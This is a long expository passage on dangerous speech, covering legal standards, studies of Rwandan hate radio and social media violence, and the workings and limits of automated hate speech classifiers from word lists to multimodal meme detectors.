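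The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted in 2012, sets out six factors for deciding whether speech amounts to criminal incitement: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form, how widely the speech spread, and how likely it was to cause harm. Most of these resemble elements of Benesch's framework, and the main addition is intent. Under the plan, recklessness is not enough, so someone who passes on a false rumour in sincere fear should not be convicted of incitement. For Benesch, the rumour is just as dangerous when the person believes it, and sincerity may make it more persuasive.

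US law is narrower in other respects. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about possible revenge against the government. The court held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The test applies regardless of the target, so it can cover a call to attack journalists. But it protects most speech that prepares people for violence over months or years. The United States ratified the covenant with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict constitutionally protected speech.

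| | Dangerous speech | Article 20(2) and the Rabat factors | Brandenburg test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Any group that the audience sees as distinct | National, racial or religious group | Any |
| Hatred | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Intent | Not required | Required | Required |
| Harm | Physical violence | Discrimination, hostility or violence | Lawless action |
| Likelihood | Increased risk | Reasonable probability | Likely and imminent |
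| Response | Usually education or counterspeech | States must prohibit it | States may punish it |

The difference between preparing people for violence and calling for it was central to the trial of the founders of Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM). Hutu hardliners had set up the station, which began broadcasting in Rwanda in July 1993. One witness said RTLM spread petrol through the country "little by little", so that one day it could set the whole country on fire. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted two of the station's executives and the editor of the newspaper *Kangura* of inciting genocide, among other crimes, although much of the evidence concerned ambiguous language.

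The tribunal's appeals chamber narrowed the judgment in 2007. It held that RTLM's broadcasts in the months before the genocide began on 6 April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that prosecutors had not shown them to be direct incitement to genocide. It did find direct incitement in later broadcasts. Under Benesch's framework, the early broadcasts could already be highly dangerous. However, courts do not always require violence to be imminent. The Supreme Court of Canada found reasonable grounds to believe that Mugesera had incited genocide in the 1992 speech, 17 months before the killing started.

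### Evidence that speech contributes to violence

The Rwandan radio station RTLM is the most closely studied case of speech and mass violence. It mixed popular music and gossip with reports of atrocities by Tutsi rebels, and its presenters called Tutsis *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. Once the genocide began, they encouraged listeners to kill Tutsis and warned that Hutus who refused might die too. Journalists nicknamed the station "Radio Machete", and many accounts describe it as a main cause of the genocide.

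The political scientist Scott Straus rejected that account in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) and summarised the evidence in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. The genocide took place across the country, including areas that RTLM's signal probably did not reach, and it did not consistently start earliest where reception was likely to be good. Most of the killing was over by early May, but the most inflammatory recorded broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. That comparison is weak because few recordings survive, and only four of the 34 transcripts Straus analysed were known to come from the first month.

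Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered a direct question about radio, about 85% said it had not led them to take part in attacks. None named it as their most important reason. Most described a visit from a local official, another influential person or a group of violent men. Perpetrators may misjudge or misreport their motives, but blaming the radio could have been a convenient excuse, so it is more notable that so few did. Straus concluded that RTLM had prompted some attacks, especially around the capital, Kigali, and had encouraged some of the most violent perpetrators, but that its overall effect was marginal.

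The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott looked for an effect that perpetrators might not recognise. Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive RTLM while another nearby could not, because a hill blocked the signal. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, treated these differences as a natural experiment. Software calculated what share of each village's area had reception, and records from local courts showed how many people from each place the authorities had prosecuted for genocide crimes. The comparison covered 1,065 villages and took this form:

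log(prosecutions + 1) = β × RTLM coverage + controls + commune effect + error

The commune effect limits the comparison to villages within the same commune, a local administrative area. The controls include altitude and distance from the transmitter, which might affect violence independently of coverage. The coefficient β, which measures how participation changed with coverage, was roughly 0.5, so full coverage was associated with 62–69% more prosecutions than no coverage. Few villages had close to full coverage, and a typical difference in coverage was associated with 12–13% more prosecutions.

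Yanagizawa-Drott then estimated that without RTLM, about 51,000 fewer people would have taken part, or 10% of all participants. Among members of militias and other organised groups, the station accounted for 29% of participants, or about 22,000 people. Coverage in their own village accounted for only about 6,000 of these. Coverage in nearby villages accounted for the other 16,000, perhaps because militiamen who had heard the broadcasts recruited others.

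Two checks support the interpretation that RTLM's content mattered. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no detectable effect. A household survey also found higher mortality among the children of surviving women in places with better RTLM reception. The estimate remains rough because prosecutions are an imperfect count of perpetrators and the calculation ignores anything the organisers might have done to replace the station. The study had no village-level figures for deaths, so its suggestion that RTLM caused about 50,000 of them is speculative.

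These results conflict with Straus's less than they seem to. A man recruited in person by a militia leader could truthfully say that radio had not led him to kill, even if the leader had been acting on a broadcast. Both accounts also attribute most of the violence to other causes. But they disagree about the power of the station's transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west. Straus cited trial testimony that it was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali, while Yanagizawa-Drott used government specifications that put it at 1,000 watts. If the testimony was right, the coverage map used for the 10% estimate is wrong. In a later version of the argument, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), Straus still described the effects as "conditional and marginal".

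Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objected that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and at neighbours' houses, and passed on what they heard. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told others the news. Errors of this kind would usually make the broadcasts' effect look smaller than it was. They could exaggerate the effect only if they were linked to violence, and Danning suggested that the way people settled on hillsides and in valleys might have created such a link.

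Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested whether RTLM reception helped to predict participation. After fitting Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, Danning used it to predict which of two villages from the remaining quarter had more perpetrators. The model was right 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it. This is a reason for caution about the 10% figure, but it does not show that the broadcasts had no effect. A factor behind a tenth of participation could add very little to predictions that already account for each village's commune, terrain and location. Danning also cites a 2017 study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm that found no link between radio coverage and killing across whole communes, but that comparison misses the differences between neighbouring villages that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on.

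*The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 film that glorified the Ku Klux Klan, includes a scene in which a white woman leaps to her death to escape a Black man. Ang (2023) found a similar pattern: lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film reached a county. In an earlier version of the study, the increase was fivefold, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Such attacks were rare in any one county, so even a fivefold increase could mean few additional attacks. The economist Robert Kaestner challenged the analysis in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023).

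The best-known evidence from social media comes from Germany, where Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook with attacks on refugees. WTXL reported that their data covered 3,335 incidents between 2015 and early 2017. When such sentiment was more common, attacks increased more in municipalities with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar ones. Heavy users might differ from other people in ways the researchers could not measure, so they also examined internet and Facebook outages. In a 2019 draft of their paper, *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, they reported that outages "fully undo" the link between social media and hate crime. The abstract of the published version (2021) still relies on outages to establish causality but does not repeat that phrase.

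The draft also found no such relationship for posts unrelated to refugees, which suggests that the subject of the posts mattered, not just time spent online. But an outage interrupts everything people do on Facebook, including arranging to meet outside a refugee hostel as well as reading frightening posts. The German results are therefore stronger evidence for a link between the platform and the attacks than for any claim about how particular posts changed people's minds.

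## Word lists, word statistics and sentiment

An analyst who applies Benesch's framework studies the audience, the speaker and the history of a conflict as well as the message. Most classifiers receive only the message, so their developers have had to look for signs of hate in its words. The simplest method is to flag every post that contains a term from a lexicon, a list of words and phrases chosen as signs of hate.

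### Matching posts against a list

The best-known list is Hatebase. According to The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase*, the organisation launched it on 25 March 2013 to help researchers detect the early stages of genocide. Volunteers added terms through a website that worked much like Wikipedia and recorded "sightings" of them, each tied to a place. The Sentinel Project's *hate in every language we need your help* (2018) reported more than 650,000 sightings of over 1,100 terms in 90 languages, and more than 1,000 users, including academics, charities and agencies.

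A term qualified for Hatebase if people commonly used it and it categorised a specific group of people by what Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?* calls "malignant, qualitative and/or subjective attributes". Hatebase covered a broader range of groups than some of the laws and policies described earlier. Its page *The Platform* lists nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class. Because class is included, a term for kulaks could have qualified. Companies could download the terms and search each new post for those used in the writer's region.

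Lexicon matching is fast, and its decisions are easy to explain because a moderator can point to the word that triggered a flag. But it flags harmless uses of listed words and misses hateful posts that contain none of them. If a list includes "vermin", the program will flag a pest control company's advertisement that uses the word. It will miss a post saying that the nicest towns all happen to have the same kind of people in them, because the post contains no listed word.

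Word lists can flag many posts that are not hateful. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, asked people to label about 25,000 tweets that contained Hatebase terms. A majority of the labellers considered only 5% of the tweets hateful, so as a classifier the list had a precision of 5%. Some tweets were in the sample because they contained "charlie" or "bird", which Hatebase listed but people seldom use as insults. The researchers recommended that anyone who had to use a word list choose a shorter, more precise one, and they published a cut-down version of Hatebase.

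The second kind of error is harder to measure, because researchers who collect posts with a lexicon never see the hateful posts it misses. It is also the more serious problem for dangerous speech. The villager's warning about the families across the river contains no word that belongs on any list, and adding "petrol" or "Friday" would flag many harmless messages.

Hatebase conceded that hate speech depends on context, but called vocabulary the "low-hanging fruit" to start with. It had not got much beyond vocabulary when it retired the service in 2022. It deleted its user data and kept the website as an archive, but nobody updates the word list now.

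### Counting words with TF-IDF

A lexicon treats every listed word as equally strong evidence of hate. A classifier trained on labelled posts can give each word its own weight and can learn that some words make hate less likely. Developers first split the posts into n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive items. The word 2-grams, or bigrams, of "the new neighbours are vermin" are "the new", "new neighbours", "neighbours are" and "are vermin".

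Character n-grams are runs of letters instead of words, and they help with altered spellings. The 3-grams of "vermin" are "ver", "erm", "rmi" and "min". If someone writes "verm1n" to get past a word list, two of the four, "ver" and "erm", still match.

Raw counts would give too much importance to words like "the". Most systems therefore use TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. For a term *t* in a post *d*, one common version of the formula is:

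TF-IDF(*t*, *d*) = (number of times *t* occurs in *d*) × ln(*N* / number of posts containing *t*)

*N* is the number of posts in the collection and ln is the natural logarithm. A term that occurs in every post gets ln(1), which is 0, and a rare term gets a high value. Take a collection of just three posts:

- A: "the new neighbours are vermin"
- B: "the new neighbours are lovely"
- C: "the vermin ate the bread"

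"Vermin" occurs in two of the three posts, so its value in each is 1 × ln(3/2), or 0.41. "Are vermin" occurs in one, so its value in that post is ln(3), or 1.10.

| Term | Posts containing it | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neighbours | 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| vermin | 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| lovely | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| are vermin | 1 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

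These values become the features *x* in the logistic regression formula given earlier. Suppose training on a larger set of posts gives a constant of −2 and weights of 1.5 for "vermin", 3 for "are vermin", −2 for "lovely" and 0 for every other term. The sum for post A is −2 + 1.5 × 0.41 + 3 × 1.10, or about 1.9, which gives a score of 0.87. The sum for post C is −2 + 1.5 × 0.41, or about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20. Post B scores 0.01.

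The bigram separates the insult from the remark about the bread, which a one-word lexicon could not do. But "rats are vermin" contains the same two features as post A and also scores 0.87, because the classifier has no information about whether the sentence is about people. Earlier researchers tried to add this information with grammatical patterns, such as an article followed by "Jewish" and a noun, or "I" followed by an intensifier, a verb of hatred and a target. Such patterns find "I really hate" followed by the name of a group, but people can express the same thought in many other ways.

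### Hateful or only offensive

Davidson and colleagues built a classifier of this type to test whether it could separate hate speech from language that is merely rude. They searched Twitter for Hatebase terms, found tweets from 33,458 users, and downloaded those users' timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. Paid workers on the website CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The workers were told to consider the context and not to treat any word as proof of hate. At least three of them judged each tweet, and the majority decided the label. This left 24,802 labelled tweets.

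The researchers reduced words to their stems and calculated TF-IDF values for single words, bigrams and trigrams. They counted parts of speech the same way, so that the program could use sequences such as pronoun–verb–noun regardless of the words. They also included two readability scores, a sentiment score, the tweet's length, and counts of hashtags, mentions, retweets and links. After comparing five types of model, they chose logistic regression, training one classifier for each label and assigning each tweet the label that scored highest.

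The classifier's overall F1 was 0.90, but its F1 for hate speech alone was 0.51, with precision of 0.44 and recall of 0.61. The overall score was high mostly because the classifier recognised offensive language well, and such language made up three-quarters of the collection. Even these results may overstate the classifier's performance, because the researchers trained the final model on the entire collection and then used it to label the same tweets.

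| Label given by people | Share of tweets | Share the classifier called hate speech | Number so classified per 10,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 61% | 305 |
| Offensive language | 76% | about 5% | 380 |
| Neither | 16.6% | about 2% | 33 |

The last column, which multiplies the published percentages, shows why precision was low. The classifier rarely misclassified an offensive tweet as hateful, but there were so many offensive tweets that these errors outnumbered the hateful tweets it correctly identified. Davidson and colleagues still had reason to keep the two labels separate. If they had counted all offensive tweets as hate speech, as some earlier researchers in effect did, hate speech would have made up about 80% of the sample instead of 5%.

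The classifier was best at finding tweets that combined several racist or homophobic slurs. The hateful tweets it labeled "neither" tended to contain no slurs or swear words. One said that anyone who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had "no right to be alive in the US" and called such people "foreign filth". Another, which called for deportations and the bulldozing of Chinatown, did contain a slur, but the slur was too rare in the training data for the classifier to learn much about it. Both tweets are closer to dangerous speech than most of the slur-filled abuse the classifier caught.

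Other hateful tweets ended up in the "offensive" category, including one that abused a Jewish user, praised Hitler and warned that the user's time was coming. That tweet contained swear words typical of offensive tweets and none of the terms most strongly associated with hate.

Some of the errors were in the workers' labels. Workers had marked a tweet complaining that curiosity was "a bitch" as hateful, perhaps because they took Curiosity for a person, and had done the same with a tweet calling for a boycott of the Redskins, an American football team, over its racist name. In a few cases the classifier correctly labelled tweets that the workers had mislabelled, such as one that said white people needed guns against "subhuman trash". The workers also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as merely offensive, and the classifier learned to do the same.

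### When the name of a group counts as evidence of hate

Davidson and colleagues found that many of the harmless tweets the classifier misjudged mentioned race, sexuality or another target of hate speech. In one, a man said how pleased he was, "as a gay man", to see an openly queer actor in a leading role.

Identity-term bias follows from how classifiers are trained. Suppose "gay" occurs in 30 of every 1,000 hateful posts and in 5 of every 1,000 harmless ones. The word is six times as common in hateful posts, so a simple statistical classifier would add ln(6), or about 1.8, to the sum for any post that contains it. A harmless post whose sum is −2 without the word would score 0.12 without it and 0.45 with it, which might be enough to send the post to a reviewer. Gay people describing their own lives are the most likely to write such posts, so a program meant to protect them would flag them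 more often than others.

Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, studied the problem in 2018 using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Their classifier was a neural network, but it too gave high toxicity scores to statements like "I am a gay man", because identity terms such as "gay" appeared disproportionately in toxic comments. They measured the bias by filling sentence templates with different identity terms and comparing the scores. To reduce it, they added harmless text containing the terms to the training data. In the invented example above, 25 more harmless uses per 1,000 posts would make the word equally common in both groups, and its weight would fall to about 0.

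Deleting identity terms from the features would be a worse remedy. Hate speech needs a target, and a classifier that ignores the names of groups cannot distinguish a sentence about Somalis from one about rats. It has to learn that a group's name is evidence of hate speech only in combination with an attack. A list of separately weighted words cannot represent that combination, and bigrams can do so only when the name and the attack are next to each other.

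### Measuring tone with VADER

Davidson and colleagues took their sentiment scores from VADER, a lexicon designed for social media that rates how positive or negative a text is and needs no training on labelled posts. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms and had ten people rate each from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They discarded terms whose average rating was 0 or on which the raters disagreed widely. Just over 7,500 remained, including "great" at 3.1, "good" at 1.9, "sucks" at −1.5 and "horrible" at −2.5.

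They then looked for ways in which the rest of a sentence changes the force of a word. Two experts went through 800 tweets and identified five, and paid raters scored altered versions of the same tweets to measure several of the effects. The values appear in the software by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*:

- Negation shortly before a word multiplies its rating by −0.74, so "not good" is mildly negative.
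- Capital letters move a rating 0.733 further from zero if the rest of the text is not in capitals.
- Words like "very" move it 0.293 further from zero, and words like "slightly" move it back by the same amount.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.
- "But" halves the ratings before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.

VADER adds the adjusted ratings and converts the sum *s* to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula *s*/√(*s*² + 15). "The food is good" has a sum of 1.9 and a score of 1.9/√18.61, or 0.44. In "The food is great, but the service is horrible", the sum is 3.1 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 1.5, or −2.2, and the score is −0.49. Hutto and Gilbert count scores of 0.05 or higher as positive and scores of −0.05 or lower as negative.

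VADER does this job well. In a test on about 4,200 tweets, its F1 for sorting them into positive, negative and neutral was 0.96. Individual people reached 0.84 when the researchers scored them against the average judgment of 20 raters. But negative is not the same as hateful. Suppose someone has posted a racist claim about Somalis and another user replies:

"What you said about Somalis is HORRIBLE!!"

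"Horrible" contributes −2.5, the capitals −0.733 and the exclamation marks −0.584. The sum is −3.82 and the score −0.70, which is strongly negative although the writer is defending the group. Now compare a version of the villager's warning:

"The families across the river have petrol. They will come to our houses on Friday."

The words are all neutral, so the score is 0. Adding "Keep a good watch on the bridge" raises it to 0.44 because of the word "good", and a message that could start a massacre then counts as positive. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, a guide to the software, gives thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5 instead, which would make the longer warning neutral.

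A warning that used words like "kill" would get a lower sentiment score than one that avoided them, but so would a news report of a real attack or a victim's account of one. The score measures only how unpleasant the words are, while the target separates hate from other anger, and how frightened the audience will be matters more for danger. In 2024, researchers who compared hateful posts with violence-provoking ones found that sentiment did not separate the two.

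Tone can still help identify hate speech. In *Indicators for characterising online hate speech and its automatic detection*, Forzinetti, Della Vedova and colleagues (2024) tested two Italian sentiment models as hate detectors alongside two classifiers built for the task. They used 3,600 tweets about Jews, Muslims, Roma and immigrants, 27.7% of which experts in education had judged hateful. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful tweets flagged and the share of other tweets left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Both sentiment models scored 0.69, while the hate classifiers scored 0.62 and 0.65.

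The comparison favoured the sentiment models, because the researchers chose those models' thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy on the same tweets and did not do this for the hate classifiers. In a breakdown that counts every hateful tweet, the sentiment models scored only 0.65 and 0.62. It is safer to conclude that all four programs performed poorly and relied on similar evidence. They did somewhat better on tweets with a violent tone, which Forzinetti and colleagues linked to the crude insults in those tweets. Several flagged a tweet that criticised people who hate but contained "terrorists", "enemy" and "dead", and missed a prejudiced tweet about Roma that contained "children" and "joking".

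### Adding emotions

Negative sentiment covers anger, fear, disgust and sadness, which are not equally relevant to hate. Some developers therefore use a separate model to estimate which emotions a post expresses. The classifier in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) receives seven probabilities for each tweet, covering fear, disgust, surprise, anger, sadness, joy and everything else. A sneering joke might score 40% disgust and 35% joy, a mixture that a single label would hide. In one version, the classifier learns how much weight to give the emotions, the tweet's wording and some automatically generated context.

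A classifier can also learn about emotion and abuse at the same time. Rajamanickam, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Modelling of Emotion and Abusive Language Detection*, presented the first model of this type. In joint training, a neural network has some layers that serve both tasks, and its weights change to reduce a combined error, which typically has the form:

total error = error on abuse labels + λ × error on emotion labels

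λ sets how much weight the emotion task gets in training. If recognising contempt helps with both tasks, training strengthens the parts of the shared layers that detect it, even when there are too few abuse examples to teach it on their own. Rajamanickam and colleagues reported that emotion features significantly improved abuse detection on more than one dataset. However, abuse is a broader category than hate speech and includes personal insults, in which anger is likely to be a better clue. Joint training also gives the network more labelled text to learn from, so a gain may not come entirely from the emotions.

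Emotion models also make mistakes that would carry over into a hate classifier. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) found that the language model Mistral strongly associated hate speech with anger, but emotion models classed some hateful posts as neutral, perhaps because the hate was implicit. Dialect causes the opposite error. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the popular emotion model SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% in African American English.

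Better emotion models would not solve the problem for dangerous speech, because they estimate the emotion a text expresses rather than the emotion it causes. The villager may write a calm, sincere message that terrifies everyone who receives it. To predict that terror, a program would need data on what the villagers already believe about the families across the river.

### From word counts to BERT

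TF-IDF treats "vermin" and "pests" as unrelated, so a classifier that has learned about one knows nothing about the other. Embeddings remove this limitation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a program learns it from large amounts of unlabelled text so that words used in similar surroundings get similar numbers. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*:

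cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u₁v₁* + *u₂v₂* + …) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If "vermin" is (0.9, 0.1), "pests" is (0.8, 0.2) and "lovely" is (−0.7, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.99 between "vermin" and "pests" and −0.68 between "vermin" and "lovely". A classifier trained on posts that call people vermin will then also give a high score to a post that calls people pests, even if no training post called them that.

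Early embeddings gave a word the same numbers in every sentence, so "vermin" had the same numbers whether it referred to people or pests. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, calculates a word's numbers from the sentence it appears in. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that repeatedly replaces each word's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers for all the words in the text. The weights depend on how relevant the words are to each other, which the network learns in training. In "the new neighbours are vermin", the numbers for "vermin" come to reflect "neighbours", and in "the vermin ate the bread" they reflect "ate" and "bread". Unlike bigrams, BERT can also relate words that are far apart.

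BERT's developers trained it to predict hidden words in a huge collection of books and Wikipedia articles. To make a hate speech classifier, a developer adds a final layer that produces a score and continues the training on labelled posts, which is called fine-tuning. The network already contains a good deal of information about grammar and meaning, so a few thousand labelled posts can be enough. Like the simpler methods, however, BERT depends on the text it receives. It can connect "vermin" with "neighbours", but it cannot determine who the neighbours are if the post does not identify them.

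### What hand-made features still add

Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, measured how much newer methods had improved on word statistics. They compared five transformers with a version of TF-IDF that favours words whose frequency differs between hateful and harmless posts. The transformers included RoBERTa, an improved BERT with 125 million adjustable weights, and the largest was gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI with 20 billion. They tested the methods on tweets from *Latent Hatred*, comments from the social networks Gab and Reddit, sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and a mixture of the three.

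They then gave each model hand-made features: the proportions of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns and interjections in the text, and measures of profanity and capital letters. The table shows macro F1 before and after adding these features for three of the six models.

| Collection | TF-IDF | RoBERTa | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Hatred* | 0.412 → 0.412 | 0.480 → 0.481 | 0.483 → 0.480 |
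| Gab and Reddit | 0.874 → 0.874 | 0.902 → 0.903 | 0.912 → 0.912 |
| Stormfront | 0.558 → 0.560 | 0.811 → 0.805 | 0.815 → 0.768 |
| Mixture | 0.777 → 0.777 | 0.856 → 0.857 | 0.863 → 0.761 |

Across six models and four collections, macro F1 rose in ten cases, fell in ten and stayed the same in four. The largest gain was 0.024 and the largest loss 0.102. The model gpt-oss-20b never gained and twice lost heavily, so its results do not support Nge and colleagues' description of these features as a low-risk improvement. The small changes in the other models could be due to chance, since the researchers split each collection into training and test posts only once. A fine-tuned transformer has probably already learned any useful information in the proportion of nouns or swear words. TF-IDF did not benefit either, so such crude summaries of grammar may contain little information about hate.

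Replacing TF-IDF with a transformer made a much bigger difference, especially on Stormfront. TF-IDF's accuracy there was 89.7%, barely above the 89% that a program would get by never flagging anything. Its macro F1 of 0.558 implies an F1 of about 0.17 on the hateful sentences, compared with about 0.66 for RoBERTa. Much of what people write on a white supremacist forum is about race but not hateful by the labellers' standard, so hateful and non-hateful sentences share vocabulary, and the way words combine matters more.

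Every model performed poorly on *Latent Hatred*. Nge and colleagues attribute this to the collection's implicit hate, which is plausible, but something else may also have gone wrong. They reported the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen hateful post above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. TF-IDF scored 0.31 and RoBERTa 0.56. A score well below 0.5 means the model ranked harmless posts higher fairly consistently, which difficult examples alone would not usually cause. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how hard implicit hate is to detect.

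When the researchers enlarged the study's collections with altered copies of posts, replacing words with synonyms and introducing typing errors, TF-IDF's accuracy on Stormfront rose from 89.7% to 98.2%, above every transformer. This result also calls for caution. TF-IDF's macro F1 was also 0.982, and the two measures matched on the other three collections as well, which would normally happen only if hateful and harmless posts were about equally common in the test data. The TF-IDF scores therefore probably come from artificially balanced data, and if altered copies of the same post were in both the training and the test data, the task would have been easier still. The transformers, whose two measures did not match, mostly got slightly worse with the altered copies.

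On Gab and Reddit, TF-IDF came within 0.04 of the best transformer. Hateful comments there tend to have a distinctive vocabulary, so counting words is still a reasonable choice for such material. It runs on an ordinary laptop, and a moderator can look up the weight of every word to see why the classifier flagged a post.

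## Images, audio and video

Hateful memes often combine an image with a short text laid over it, each harmless on its own. For example, a photo of a Somali family with the caption "Time to take out the rubbish" compares people to waste, which is hate speech under most definitions. TF-IDF and sentiment scores cannot detect such an attack because the words alone do not express it.

### Combining a picture with its caption

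The simplest approach is late fusion. One classifier scores the image, another scores the text, and the program averages the two. This works if either part is hateful alone, but it fails when the meaning depends on the pairing. Take two photos and two captions:

| | "Time to take out the rubbish" | "Meet our new Somali neighbours" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a Somali family | Hateful | Harmless |
| Photo of bin bags | Harmless | Hateful |

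Suppose the photos have scores *p₁* and *p₂*, the captions have scores *c₁* and *c₂*, and the program flags a meme when its two scores add up to more than *t*. The program flags both hateful memes only if *p₁ + c₁* and *p₂ + c₂* each exceed *t*, which means the four scores total more than 2*t*. It passes both harmless memes only if *p₁ + c₂* and *p₂ + c₁* are each *t* or less, which means the same four scores total 2*t* or less. Both conditions cannot hold, so the program misclassifies at least one of the four memes whatever the scores are.

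Another approach joins features instead of scores. The program turns the image into one list of numbers and the text into another, puts the lists end to end, and passes them to a small neural network. A plain weighted sum of the joined list would fail for the same reason as late fusion, but a network with an extra layer can learn that a caption about rubbish matters only beside a photo of people. However, the program summarises each half of the meme separately, so the image list may omit the detail that the caption makes important.

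Early fusion avoids this by giving a transformer the words and pieces of the image together. The numbers for "rubbish" then reflect the people in the photo, much as BERT's numbers for "vermin" reflect the word "neighbours". VisualBERT works this way.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has separate parts for images and text, but its developers trained them together so that a picture and its matching caption get similar embeddings. Developers of hate classifiers fine-tune it on labelled memes. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports that CLIP did much better with only the image of a meme than with only its text. This is probably because CLIP's image part can read some of the text in a picture, so an "image-only" result may depend heavily on the words in the image.

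Current vision-language models convert an image into embeddings that a large language model processes alongside a written prompt. A developer can ask such a model whether a meme is hateful, or fine-tune it on labelled examples first.

### The Hateful Memes benchmark

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) set out to build a test that a program could not pass by examining only the picture or only the words. The researchers, who worked at Facebook, started with more than a million images from public groups in the United States and narrowed them to 162,000 distinct memes. They removed memes that were not in English, contained slurs or broke certain other rules, which left about 46,000. To avoid copyright problems, annotators rebuilt the memes with licensed stock photos that kept the original meaning, and other annotators rated the results for hatefulness.

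For each hateful meme, annotators then tried to make "benign confounders", near-copies in which a new picture or a new caption removes the hate. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with a personal insult, "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The insult disappears if roses replace the skunk, or if the caption says only that skunks have a particular smell. A program that reads only the text must give the skunk and rose versions the same score, so it will get one of them wrong.

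The finished collection has 10,000 memes. Half of those in the test set are hateful, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Memes that are hateful only when the image and text are combined make up 40% of the test set, and confounders make up another 40%. Trained annotators who had not worked on the original labels reached an accuracy of 84.7%.

In 2020 the best image-only classifier barely beat guessing, and late fusion of image and text did almost no better than BERT using the text alone. Joining the image and text features didn't improve on that. Early fusion helped more, and the strongest baseline was a VisualBERT pretrained on captioned images. In the public competition that followed, Velioglu and Rose (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, combined several VisualBERT models and came third among 3,173 participants, with 76.5% accuracy on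 a new test set.

Vision-language models did not solve the benchmark without training for it. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, reported 65.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 63.2% for the much smaller open model Qwen2-VL-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the smaller model to 78.6%. The researchers raised it further by comparing each training meme with a similar one that had the same label and a similar one that had the opposite label. Training reduced this error:

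error = −ln[*e*^(*s*₊) / (*e*^(*s*₊) + *e*^(*s*₋))]

Here *s*₊ is the cosine similarity to the meme with the same label and *s*₋ is the similarity to the one with the opposite label. If a hateful meme has a similarity of 0.9 to its harmless near-copy and 0.6 to another hateful meme, the error is 0.85. If training changes these to 0.1 and 0.9, the error falls to 0.37. Training therefore focuses on the near-copies that simpler classifiers get wrong, and the method brought accuracy to 82.1%.

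| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best image-only baseline, 2020 | 52.7% |
| BERT, text only, 2020 | 62.8% |
| Late fusion, 2020 | 63.2% |
| Joined features, 2020 | 61.5% |
| VisualBERT trained on captions, 2020 | 69.5% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 72.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned with similar memes, 2025 | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained in stages, 2026 | 80.2% |
| Trained annotators | 84.7% |

Other recent work has tried to make models explain their decisions, which would help moderators. Models that wrote an explanation before their verdict had usually been less accurate than those trained on verdicts alone. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew on how platforms train human annotators, who study a policy manual instead of bare yes-or-no labels. Their model first learned the targets and types of attack, then learned to decide whether a meme was hateful.

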